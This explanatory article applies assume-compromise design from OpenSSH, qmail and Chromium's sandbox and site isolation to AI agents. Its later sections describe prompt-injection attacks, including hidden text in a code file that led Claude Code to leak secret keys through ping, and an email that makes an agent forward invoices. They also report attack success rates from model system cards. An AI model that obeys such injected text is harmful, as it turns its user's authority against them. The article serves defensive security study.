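# Assume-compromise design in browsers and operating systems as a model for AI agents

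## What is assume-compromise design?

Assume-compromise design means building software so that an attacker who takes control of one part can do only limited damage. Web browsers, phone operating systems and login servers all use it. Their developers expect attackers to find bugs in the code that handles untrusted input, such as web pages, images and network traffic, so they design the system to give that code access to little of value. Some security researchers now propose the same approach for AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a person's task by clicking, loading pages and running commands.

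The designer picks a component exposed to hostile input, assumes that an attacker has somehow gained complete control of it, and removes its access to anything its job does not require. For example, a program that unpacks photographs has to read a compressed file and produce a picture. It does not need the network or the user's documents, so the designer removes the program's access to both.

The limits that remain on a compromised component, called its containment, must be enforced from outside, because an attacker who controls a program also controls any checks the program makes on itself. Usually, the exposed component sends requests to a *reference monitor*, a trusted part that permits or refuses each request according to a *policy* (the rules for which requests are allowed). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several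 universities, counts the monitor, the policy, the isolation machinery and the host operating system as the *trusted computing base*, the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. "Trusted" here means that security depends on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust, so designers try to keep the trusted computing base small.

### From shared computers to login servers

The reasoning goes back to the time-shared computers of the 1970s, where many people kept their files on one machine. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, reported on penetration exercises involving a large number of general-purpose systems. In every case, users could write programs that accessed information they had no right to. Because nobody had a complete method for building a large system without such flaws, the paper offered eight design principles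 that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

The best known is *least privilege*, which gives every program and user only the permissions the job requires. Its main purpose, they wrote, is to limit "the damage that can result from an accident or error". Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a system tends to lock someone out, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let someone in and may go unnoticed.

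OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to a computer over a network, applies these principles against deliberate attack rather than just accident or error. Its server used to run throughout with the powers of the superuser, the Unix account that may do anything, because it needed the machine's private key and had to open terminals for users at any point in a session. One exploitable mistake could therefore give an attacker control of the whole machine. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes a remedy called privilege separation. For each connection, the server runs a privileged monitor, which keeps the superuser's powers, and an unprivileged process, which handles all the network traffic. The unprivileged process runs under an otherwise unused user ID, and the only part of the file system it can see is an empty directory. The design assumes that an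 attacker gains complete control of this process.

A login by password then goes like this:

1. The client asks for a set of numbers with which to set up encryption. The unprivileged process cannot open the file that lists them, so it asks the monitor, which chooses a suitable set and sends it back.
2. The server has to prove its identity. The unprivileged process asks the monitor to sign a digest of everything the two sides have exchanged, and gets back the signature. The private key stays in the monitor.
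3. The client gives a user name. The unprivileged process has no access to the password database, so it passes the name on. The monitor stores the name and replies whether it is valid.
4. The client sends a password. The monitor checks it and answers yes or no.
5. After a yes, the unprivileged process hands over the state of the connection and exits. The monitor starts a new process that takes on the identity of the logged-in user. When this process needs a terminal, which only the superuser can create, the monitor creates one and passes it across.

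The policy is a table of permitted requests that changes as the login advances. At the start, the monitor accepts only the first two requests. Once encryption is in place, it accepts only a user name, and after that the requests that check passwords or keys. The monitor shuts down if it receives anything else. An attacker who has captured the unprivileged process therefore cannot get a terminal early, and claiming that the password was right doesn't help, because the monitor checks it.

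Provos and colleagues examined five holes in earlier versions of OpenSSH, each of which could have given an attacker superuser powers, and found that the separation would have prevented that in every case. One hole was in zlib, a compression library written by other people, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. Some of the five were unknown when the team built the separation. The team changed only about 950 of 44,000 lines and added about 3,000 more, and an uncompressed login slowed only slightly, from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds. About two thirds of the code, including libraries, now runs without privilege. Provos and colleagues infer that two thirds of future mistakes will give an attacker no extra powers, which holds only if mistakes are spread evenly through the code.

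An attacker who has captured a process can still use it to send malformed requests that exploit a mistake in the monitor, so the channel between the two needs the closest inspection. OpenSSH's *release 10.0* moved user authentication into a separate program, and version 10.4, released in July 2026, tightened the checks on data passed between the separated processes (OpenSSH, 2026). Version 10.4 also stops if the Linux sandbox around the server fails to start. Earlier versions logged the failure and continued, which is the kind of default Saltzer and Schroeder warned against.

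The separation does not protect the user's files after login, because the new process holds all of the user's permissions and can reach those files without going through the monitor. This is reasonable for a login server, since the person best placed to take control of the process has just proved a right to the files. An AI agent also works with its user's permissions, but it often reads text written by strangers, so the people best placed to take control of it may have no right to those files.

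Unix keeps different users' processes apart, but traditionally every program a person runs has that person's full authority. Phones also isolate apps from each other. Android's *Application Sandbox* gives each app its own user ID and process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the separation. One app cannot read another's data or dial the phone without permission. On a properly configured device, an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel to break out of the sandbox. Android has added more layers over the years, including a filter on the kernel calls that apps may make, because any one layer could fail.

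### Does limiting damage make a system secure?

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wrote the mail server qmail, thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In 1997 he offered a cash reward to anyone who published a security hole in qmail. Ten years later, the software was on more than a million servers and nobody had claimed the reward. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". He argued that reducing a program's permissions may reduce the damage from some holes, but almost never fixes them.

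His example is a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up the network addresses of websites. Researchers had confined the helper so that it could not access the disk. An attacker could still use a bug in the helper to take it over, falsify the addresses it returned and steal the user's web connections. Bugs in the helper could violate the user's security requirements both before and after the confinement, and somebody still had to fix them.

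Bernstein proposes a stricter test. A component counts as untrusted only if it cannot violate the user's security requirements whatever it does and however many bugs it has. Some programs can pass. He describes a converter that turns a compressed JPEG picture into a plain bitmap, locked up so that it can read its input, write its output and use a limited amount of memory. An attacker who seizes the converter with a rigged picture can make it produce any bitmap at all. But the attacker could have done that anyway, by sending an ordinary picture of the same thing, so the capture gains nothing. (The argument assumes that nobody needs one part of a picture protected from another, and that the processor does not leak secrets between processes.)

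The Netscape helper fails because it handles data from many sources, and each source needs protection from the others. Bernstein makes the same criticism of operating systems in general, because confining a mail reader does not stop an attacker from using one message to steal or corrupt the others. His own software also fails this standard. He put none of qmail's code in such a prison, and he credits its security record entirely to having few bugs. OpenSSH does better, at least before login, because it gives each connection its own unprivileged process. An attacker who captures that process gets mostly their own session, though they can still open network connections from inside the machine.

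The reply is that some security failures do more damage than others. *Qmail retrospective* (2025), a programmer's commentary on Bernstein's paper, agrees that the hole still needs fixing but distinguishes an attacker who crashes an online shop from one who steals the customers' names, addresses and card details. Adrian Colyer (2018), reviewing the same paper, accepted the overall argument and doubted only the claim that least privilege brings a system no closer to being secure.

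Qmail's later history provides some evidence. In 2005 the researcher Georgi Guninski reported an arithmetic overflow in the software. Bernstein denied that it was a security hole, arguing that nobody gives the program that receives mail enough memory to trigger it. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) showed that the flaw also affected the program that delivers mail to local users, and that none of the packages its researchers examined limited that program's memory. By sending one enormous message, the security firm's team could run commands as any user on the machine except root (the superuser) and a few system accounts. The attack could not reach root because qmail runs the delivery program with the recipient's permissions and delivers root's mail under a separate, less privileged account.

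The case partly supports both sides. An attacker who can act as nearly any user can already do most of what users fear, as Bernstein had said of bugs in code like this. Yet his preferred defence, writing code with very few bugs, had left an exploitable one in place for at least fifteen years, while the limit on privilege held. According to Qualys, Bernstein blames the operating system's startup scripts for not capping the program's memory, but such a cap is also a restriction imposed from outside the program. It seems fair to keep both measures. Limiting privilege usefully reduces the damage, but a component's bugs still need fixing unless it passes Bernstein's test.

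### Agents, prompt injection and the confused deputy

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as an AI model that works with computer systems on a person's behalf by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. For example, a user might ask it to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The model chooses an action, such as a search, reads the result, and chooses the next action until the task is done.

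Much of what an AI agent reads comes from people other than its user. *Prompt injection* is text in a page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as instructions. Lawrence, who works on browser security at Microsoft, compares it in *AI Injection Attacks* (2025) to a well-known software attack in which an attacker overfills a space meant for data and the computer runs the excess as code. Processor designers later added a way to mark regions of memory as data that must never be executed. Language models have no equivalent marking, because the user's request and a stranger's web page reach the model as one stream of text. An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it reads. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, it has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool.

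*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives an example involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. Someone showed that text hidden in a code file could direct the agent to read secret keys from the developer's machine and then ping an address containing the keys. Looking up that address sent them to the attacker.

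Norm Hardy had described the same failure in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*. In his story, a company that rented out computer time kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write to that directory because it recorded usage statistics there. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

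The compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. It had no bug in the ordinary sense, and nobody had broken into it. A *confused deputy* is a program like this, with legitimate authority that someone else tricks it into using. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify a file and grant access to it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which the user did not have.

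A browsing agent is a deputy with far wider authority. If its user is logged in to a bank and a mail account, every click it makes carries those logins, whether the user or a stranger's page prompted it. This is *ambient authority*, permission that comes with the session and applies to every action. Lawrence notes that an agent on an isolated machine, with no user data and no ambient authority, could do little harm. It also could not book a restaurant table, order flowers and email the calendar reminder. The photograph converter could do its whole job without network access, but an agent's job often requires the permissions that make it dangerous.

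*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that builders should nevertheless treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it, as an operating system does with a process. If the model enforces security itself, it remains part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues object that a model acting as reference monitor might correctly refuse forbidden requests 99 percent of the time, and attackers would look for the remaining 1 percent. Bernstein's test is harder to satisfy, because a model that reads the user's mail and a stranger's page in one stream is a program with many sources, and isolating the whole agent does not separate those sources from each other.

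How much a wall can do also depends on how the attacker deceives the agent. A *fooled agent* is either hijacked or misled. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the week's email, and one message contains "forward the latest invoices to this address". An agent that forwards them is a *hijacked agent*, because it has begun to follow an attacker's instructions. Now suppose the user asks an agent to buy a well-reviewed phone charger, and a shop has filled its page with fake reviews. An agent that buys the shop's worthless charger is a *misled agent*, because it still pursues its user's goal but relies on false information.

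A reference monitor can stop the invoices from being emailed without detecting the deception, because summarising email does not require sending any. The charger purchase is harder to stop because the user asked for a purchase and the price was within the limit. A policy strict enough to refuse that payment would also refuse payment for the honest shop's charger.

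## How do browsers contain a compromised renderer?

Web browsers download pages written by strangers and run the programs inside them. Until 2008, most browsers did this in the same process that held the user's cookies and saved passwords. In Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1, that process usually had all of the user's permissions. An attacker who exploited a single bug in the image decoder, for example, could read the user's files or install software.

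Google released Chrome in 2008 with a different structure, which Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, compare to OpenSSH's privilege separation. (Chromium is the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome.) A *renderer*, which the paper calls the rendering engine, parses web pages and runs their code. The *browser process*, which the paper calls the browser kernel, deals with the operating system on the user's behalf. They divide the work like this:

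| Renderer | Browser process |
|---|---|
| Parsing HTML, stylesheets and XML | Cookies, history and saved passwords |
| Decoding images | Network connections and encryption |
| Running JavaScript | Downloads, disk cache and clipboard |
| Laying out and drawing the page | Windows and the address bar |

The designers gave the renderer most of the parsing and decoding because that kind of code had produced many past vulnerabilities. The renderer even decodes the small icon that represents a website in the browser's own controls. The browser process downloads the icon file and sends it to a renderer, which returns a plain bitmap for the browser process to copy to the screen. A malicious icon might take over the renderer, but the browser process never runs the vulnerable decoder.

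### The attacker Chromium assumed

Barth and colleagues assume that the attacker owns a web address with a valid security certificate, can persuade people to visit it, and knows an unpatched bug that lets the attacker run any code in the browser. The address, certificate and server cost about $5. In an earlier study, the researchers attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50.

The design tries to stop this attacker from doing three things:

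- installing malicious software that survives the user closing the browser;
- recording what the user types in other programs;
- reading sensitive files on the user's disk.

Chrome contains a compromised renderer by running it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explains how this worked on Windows. Every Windows process has an access token, which works like an ID card. When the process tries to open a file, Windows compares the token with the file's list of permitted users. Chrome removes the privileges from the renderer's token and adds a second list of groups, containing only a null user with no permissions. Windows then requires both lists to pass, so practically every check fails. The screen and keyboard have no such lists, so Chrome runs the renderer on a separate desktop where it cannot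 monitor either.

The renderer has to go through the browser process for nearly everything. It draws into an off-screen bitmap, and the browser process copies the result into the page area of the window. The browser process receives keystrokes first and forwards only those meant for the page. The renderer can request web addresses, but the browser process refuses most requests for files on the user's disk.

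Browsers can't simply block file uploads, because webmail users need to attach documents. But if any renderer could upload any file, a compromised one could send the whole disk to an attacker. In Chromium, the browser process therefore displays the file picker itself and records which files the user chooses. Choosing a file counts as permission to upload it, so the user doesn't see a second prompt. A compromised renderer can still send the chosen file to the wrong website, but it can't make the browser process treat a different file as the user's choice.

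### Evidence from 129 vulnerabilities

To evaluate the design, Barth and colleagues examined the 129 vulnerabilities that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008, and worked out which part of Chromium each would have affected. They placed 87 in the renderer. Of the 54 vulnerabilities that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox would have limited the damage. Eleven would have been in the browser process, and the team could not classify the other five.

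Eight of those eleven came from failures to check the inputs to operating system calls. Moving more code into the sandbox would not have helped with these, because the browser has to make those calls somewhere. Plug-ins such as Flash left another hole, because they ran outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions.

Chromium's own designers produced these figures by sorting other browsers' bugs, and Barth and colleagues concede that counting vulnerabilities is an imperfect measure. A bug in Chromium provided a more direct test. After building the sandbox but before the first beta release, the team learned that Chromium's XML parser would fetch any address named in a document and insert the contents. A page at attacker.com could therefore request a password file on the user's disk or a page at bank.com. The renderer passed on both kinds of request unchecked. The browser process blocked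 access to the file, but it would fetch the bank's page.

### What did the first design leave out?

Chromium's 2008 design did not try to protect one website from another if an attacker had compromised the renderer. Normally, the *same-origin policy* provides this protection by stopping content from one origin from reading or altering content from another. An *origin* is the scheme, host and port in a web address. Chromium relied on the renderer to enforce the policy, so an attacker who controlled the renderer could ignore the policy, collect the cookies for every website and read every saved password.

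Barth and colleagues accepted this for compatibility. Web pages routinely include images, scripts and frames from other sites, and earlier research browsers that separated sites more strictly had broken many existing pages. Chromium instead treated the whole web as one party and the user as another, so the browser process could apply fairly simple rules without interpreting what was happening inside a page.

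The paper also puts phishing out of scope, meaning attacks that trick someone into giving a dishonest website their password. A compromised renderer makes phishing more convincing because it can alter a window showing the honest site. Chromium had separate features against phishing, such as highlighting the domain name in the address bar, but the split between processes did not strengthen them. The split also did not stop a compromised renderer from reading pages on an organisation's internal network, or protect users from bugs in the websites they visited.

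### How site isolation protects one site from another

By the late 2010s, people kept much of their private data on websites, so an attacker could do serious harm without access to the disk. A malicious page could also load another site in a frame or pop-up and bring its data into the same renderer, so the attacker didn't have to wait for the victim to open that site.

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome gave each site its own renderer. A site consists of a scheme and a registered domain, so mail.example.com and shop.example.com are different origins but belong to the same site. Separating every origin would have been safer, but up to 13.4 percent of page loads used an old feature that changes a page's origin while it is running, and Chrome separated only sites to keep those pages working. As a result, a compromised renderer can still attack other origins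 within its site.

Suppose a user logs in to bank.com and then opens evil.com in another tab. The browser process works out the site from the address and locks a renderer to evil.com. The page exploits a bug that gives the attacker complete control of this renderer. The attacker then tries to get the bank's cookies.

An attacker who controls the evil.com renderer has to request bank.com's cookies from the browser process, because they are not in the renderer's memory. According to Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, the browser process gives each renderer a cookie channel that works only for origins within its own site, so the evil.com renderer has no channel for bank.com. If the attacker forges a message that names bank.com, the browser process can compare that name with the site to which it locked the renderer. An uncompromised renderer makes its own checks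 and never sends such a request, so the browser process can treat a mismatch as a sign of compromise and terminate the renderer.

The attacker might next put bank.com in a frame on the malicious page. This used to bring the bank's data into the same process, but Chrome now loads the frame in a separate renderer and combines the two images outside both renderers. Supporting such frames was the most disruptive part of the project. Even searching for a word in a page had to change, because Chrome now collects results from several processes without revealing one site's content to another.

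All of these checks rely on facts that the browser process established for itself: which process sent a message, which site that process may serve, and which page each frame last loaded. The attacker can put false statements into a message but cannot alter the browser process's records.

Chrome's engineers sometimes failed to follow this principle. In their 2019 conference talk *Site Isolation*, Oskov and Reis warned that the "Renderer process can lie to you" and gave IndexedDB, which lets websites store data in the browser, as an example. Each request included a field stating the origin, and the browser process accepted whatever the renderer put there without checking it. Any compromised renderer could therefore list, read or delete other sites' data. Chrome now ties each IndexedDB channel to one origin, taken from the browser process's own record.

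The attacker can also request the bank's account page as if it were an image. Pages can include images from other sites, so Chrome cannot refuse all such requests. Instead, the network component examines the response before it reaches the renderer. Chrome withholds the response if it is HTML, XML or JSON (a common data format), because these normally don't belong in another site's page.

This filter has to guess what a file contains, because many websites label their files wrongly. Some label scripts as HTML, and other sites' pages depend on those scripts. Chrome therefore checks the beginning of each file to confirm that it matches its label. Reis and colleagues found that the filter blocked less than 1 percent of responses with this check, but would have blocked 20 percent using the labels alone. To remain compatible with existing websites, Chrome lets doubtful files through, and it does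 not isolate ordinary images, video, scripts or stylesheets from other sites at all.

Chromium lists other gaps. On Android, only some sites get their own renderer, generally those where the user has typed a password. Chrome also trusts its developer tools, an exception that matters for some browser agents. A compromised renderer can still forge some user gestures, for example to open unlimited pop-up windows.

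Another gap involves SameSite cookies, which websites use to stop other sites' pages from making requests with the user's login. Chromium does not yet prevent a compromised renderer from forging a request that carries another site's SameSite cookies. If evil.com forges a request to the user's bank this way, the browser is again a confused deputy, using its ambient authority on evil.com's behalf. The attacker might not be able to read the bank's reply, but the bank may already have acted on the request.

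### Spectre

Google began work on site isolation to contain bugs in the renderer. In 2018, a family of attacks called *Spectre* made that work more urgent. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions they will need and running them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. Spectre attacks use those traces to work out the contents of memory that a program should not be able to read.

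Researchers showed that ordinary JavaScript on a web page could read other data in the same process. The attack did not need a browser bug, so browser developers could not fix this with an ordinary patch. As long as two sites shared a renderer, one might be able to read the other's data.

The common form of the attack measures tiny differences in how long the processor takes to fetch data. Most browsers responded by making their clocks less precise, rounding times to between 20 microseconds and a millisecond. They also disabled a feature for sharing memory between threads, because attackers could use it to build a precise clock. Reis and colleagues judged these measures ineffective. There are many other ways to build a clock, attackers can amplify the time differences until a coarse clock can detect them, and some leaks don't depend on the cache. Disabling shared memory also removed a feature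 that legitimate applications, such as the design program AutoCAD, relied on.

Browser developers also changed their JavaScript compilers, which translate a page's code into processor instructions. They added barriers and extra checks to keep the processor from accessing forbidden data while running instructions on a guess. But new variants of the attack kept appearing, and some were difficult for any compiler to block. The extra checks also slowed some workloads by up to 15 percent. Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that the approach was impractical.

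Site isolation assumes that the attack will succeed within a process and puts other sites' valuable data in different processes. With site isolation in place, Chrome restored the precise clocks and the shared memory feature, and removed the compiler changes. Site isolation does not help against related attacks that read across process boundaries or from the operating system's kernel, which need fixes in the operating system and the processor. It also does not protect cross-site data that still enters a renderer, such as images.

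### Costs and results

The project took five years and changed or added about 450,000 lines of code. Chrome first isolated extensions, then let companies choose which sites to isolate, and later turned isolation on for all desktop users.

Reis and colleagues compared Chrome users with and without site isolation over two weeks in October 2018. The median number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2. Each was smaller, so total memory use increased by only 9 to 13 percent. The time before a page first displayed any content rose by at most 2.25 percent, partly because Chrome starts new processes while it waits for the network and keeps a spare one ready. The delay increased more when users went back or forward to a page already in the cache. At the fast end of the range, it rose by 28 percent, from 177 to 227 milliseconds.

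These figures depend on how people use their browsers. When the team loaded single pages with nothing else open, one page that needed ten renderers used 89 percent more memory. The increase is smaller for people with several tabs open, because frames from the same site can share a process.

The team found 94 bugs reported in Chrome from 2014 to 2018 that let attackers bypass the same-origin policy and read pages from other origins. Apart from the exceptions above, site isolation mitigates these bugs because the other site's page is no longer in the attacker's process. Chrome received nine reports of such bugs in the six months before the launch and two in the six months after, both of which site isolation mitigated.

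Two against nine is a small sample, and researchers may have started looking elsewhere. Reis and colleagues expected that shift. They had already seen attacks on data that Chrome did not isolate, including 14 bugs that exposed images or media from other sites. They had also seen bugs that tricked Chrome into putting two sites in one process. The 94 earlier bugs are stronger evidence, because the new design covers them regardless of what researchers look for next.

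### The Rule of 2

Not all the dangerous code in a browser belongs in a renderer. For the rest, Chrome's security team uses a rule of thumb, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates to 2019. Willison also notes its similarity to the "lethal trifecta", his own warning about AI agents. According to Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a piece of code should have no more than two of these properties:

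- it handles untrustworthy inputs;
- its authors wrote it in an unsafe language;
- it runs with high privilege.

In an unsafe language such as C or C++, a small mistake can let an attacker overwrite memory and take over the program. Of 130 critical bugs in Chromium's public records in March 2019, all but about five were obviously caused by memory corruption.

A programmer who wants to add an image decoder to the browser process can comply by writing it in a memory-safe language such as Rust, running it in a sandbox, or having the browser accept files only from a source it can verify cryptographically, such as Google itself. Sandboxing works best if the decoder returns something simple that the privileged code can easily check, such as the plain bitmap from Bernstein's picture converter.

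The Chromium project acknowledges that some of its older code breaks the rule. On Windows, for example, the process that handles network traffic is written in C++ and runs without a sandbox by default.

A recent attack on Samsung phones shows what can happen when code has all three properties. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's threat intelligence group, describes a Samsung service that scanned the images and videos stored on a phone. The service used a C++ library to decode images and did not run it in a sandbox. Attackers made malicious image files, apparently to send over WhatsApp, and needed only one bug in the library to reach every picture and video in the phone's shared media store.

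### How has the sandbox held against real attacks?

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 *zero-days* in 2025, meaning flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was public. Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of them, a historic low. They see this as a sign that browser defences are working, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding, so some of the decline may reflect attacks that went undetected.

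For Chrome alone, counts of exploited zero-days vary by source. ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) gives eight for 2025, while SecurityWeek found six on Google's own tracker and seven in a US government catalogue. The 2026 total had reached eight by 10 November, according to *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026). *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a single update in September 2026 fixed 230 bugs.

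Individual flaws are better evidence about containment than the totals. In February 2026, attackers were exploiting a flaw in the code that handles stylesheets, which let them run code inside the sandbox. SecurityWeek judged that they would probably need another flaw to take over the computer, but might be able to steal data from the browser without one. In April, Google fixed an exploited flaw in a graphics component. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability in Google Chrome* (2026) describes it as useful to an attacker who had already compromised the renderer, so it looks like the second step in an attack that combines two flaws.

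Some attackers do escape the sandbox. In March 2025, Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, detected an espionage campaign against Russian media, universities and government bodies. Kaspersky's *Operation ForumTroll* reports that the attackers bypassed Chrome's sandbox "as if it didn't even exist". Victims received personal invitations to a scientific forum, and clicking the link in Chrome was enough to infect their computers.

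The flaw was in how Chrome's sandbox interacted with Windows. Windows programs refer to resources by numbers called handles, and Chrome did not properly check for a few numbers that have special meanings. A compromised renderer could pass these numbers through Chrome's internal messages to obtain handles that let it insert code into more privileged processes. Firefox's developers then found a related problem in their browser, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited in Attacks by Mem3nt0 mori*.

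Charrier and colleagues found that all the browser sandbox escapes they identified from 2025 went through the operating system or the device's hardware, and none relied on a flaw generic to the sandbox. The Chromium team acknowledged this weakness in 2008, writing that a sandbox built on Windows could not protect against flaws in Windows' own security model. The operating system belongs to the browser's trusted computing base, and Chrome's developers can fix only part of it.

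Even so, the sandbox made these attacks harder. One attack on Android phones combined a flaw in the renderer with another in a graphics library and a third in a hardware driver. Defenders can stop a chain like that by fixing any one of the flaws. Kaspersky never obtained the exploit that compromised the renderer in the ForumTroll attack, but fixing the sandbox escape blocked the whole attack. In November 2026, Google patched another critical escape, according to WindowsForum's *Chrome Critical Update Fixes CVE-2026-134401 Sandbox Escape* (2026).

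### Four conditions that made containment work

Chromium's engineers do not offer a general theory of when containment works. The following four conditions are an inference from their experience:

1. The component's honest job needs little valuable authority. A renderer for evil.com needs evil.com's data and somewhere to draw. Chrome can take away nearly everything else without breaking the page.
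2. One fixed rule fits every case. Chrome can limit a renderer to its own site's data whether the site is a bank or a newspaper, so nobody has to write a policy for each page. Where the rule fitted badly, as with mislabelled scripts, Chrome had to make exceptions.
3. The enforcer can judge requests from facts the component cannot forge. The browser process knows which site it assigned to each renderer and which file the user picked. When it believed what the renderer told it instead, as with IndexedDB, the protection failed.
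4. False output from the component does little harm. A captured renderer can draw whatever it likes in its own part of the window, but evil.com could have drawn the same thing with an ordinary web page.

Phishing violated the fourth condition before Chrome existed. A fake bank page is false output that does harm when someone believes it and types in a password. Site isolation should stop a compromised evil.com renderer from altering the real bank's page, but it cannot stop evil.com from displaying a copy. The browser process then lets the renderer send the password to evil.com, because the user typed it into evil.com's own page. The sandbox restricts the renderer but not the user, who still has full access to the bank account. An AI agent that reads the page on the user's behalf may have that access too.

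## How reliably can a model resist being fooled?

Browser designers contain the renderer because decades of experience have shown that its code will have exploitable bugs. Training might be able to teach a language model to ignore every instruction hidden in a web page, and an agent's designer would then have much less reason to contain it. Models have improved a great deal at this, and in one 2026 test no attack on a browser agent succeeded.

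### One stream of tokens

A language model receives its input as a sequence of *tokens*, numbers that stand for words or parts of words. When a user asks an agent to summarise the week's email, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of every message go into one sequence. The model processes the whole sequence in the same way to choose its next action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as the fundamental vulnerability, because nothing in the sequence forces the model to follow instructions in some parts and treat the rest only as data.

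The operating system marks each region of memory as writable or executable, but not both, and puts untrusted data in a writable region. The processor won't execute that data whatever it contains, so an attacker can't get past the check by writing cleverer data.

Database developers solved a more closely related problem called SQL injection, named after the language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a website finds customers with the command `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '...'` and pastes whatever a visitor types between the quotation marks. A visitor can type a closing quotation mark followed by their own command, and the database may run it. Developers prevent this with a prepared statement. The website first sends the command with a blank in place of the name, and the database works out the command's structure. The website then sends the name. Because the structure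 is already fixed, the database treats anything in the blank as a name.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection could mislead people. Developers can fix the underlying cause of SQL injection, but the centre thought prompt injection might never be fully mitigated, because a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions.

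Developers label the parts of the sequence so that a model can tell a user's message from a web page, and they train the model to give the web page less authority. But only this training makes the model follow the labels, and no separate mechanism enforces them. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, persistent attackers have consistently found ways around such labels and around detectors that search incoming text for hidden instructions. Attackers can also put instructions in images, audio and video.

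A hard barrier may not be desirable either, because an agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads, such as a tool's documentation. It therefore needs a more complicated policy for finding the instructions in the data and deciding which to follow. Security engineers have rules about where an ordinary running program may jump next, but the paper finds no equivalent for agents. It also leaves open whether anyone can precisely define the separation between instructions and data, or build a practical model that provably maintains it.

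A model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still be fooled. After processors began blocking the execution of data, attackers learned to chain together fragments of code already in the program. Likewise, an agent could do harm without following any outside instructions if false information from a page ended up in the details of an action, such as the address on an email. Prompt-injection tests measure whether an agent follows an attacker's instructions, so experiments with manipulative pages have to measure separately whether false information misleads it.

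### What the tests found

AI companies publish their test results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a new model. A success rate means little unless the reader knows who attacked, how many attempts they had and whether the company had added safeguards around the model, such as a detector for suspicious text.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports separate tests of coding, computer use and browser use against attackers who change their approach when an attempt fails. According to VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards. But VentureBeat also reported that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and most attacks eventually succeeded.

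Anthropic tested its Claude for Chrome browser extension, running the earlier Opus 4.5, against its own automated attacker. The attacker tries and combines many injection techniques known to work, and it had 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Model and task | Attempts allowed | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
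| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | not needed |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The rows show that a model's resistance depends heavily on the task. A company that quoted only the coding result for Opus 4.6 would be accurate but would leave a customer who wanted a computer-use agent badly misinformed. The rows come from different tests, so they don't show which model is safer.

Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, did much better. Anthropic found that its largest gains over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in the agent-safety suite were in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder, a German technology news site, no attackers succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by Gray Swan, a security firm, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 percent against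 Opus 4.8.

Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the true success rate may not be zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, a true rate as high as 2.3 percent would still produce no successes one time in twenty. They aren't a random sample, because real attackers will look for whatever the testers left out.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from October 2026. The model resisted 99.99 percent of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13 percent of indirect injections, where the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The failure rate is nearly 300 times higher for indirect injection, which is the kind of attack that matters for a browsing agent. Such attacks have worked on commercial products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, where a flaw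 called EchoLeak let an attacker extract data without the victim doing anything (Cross, 2026).

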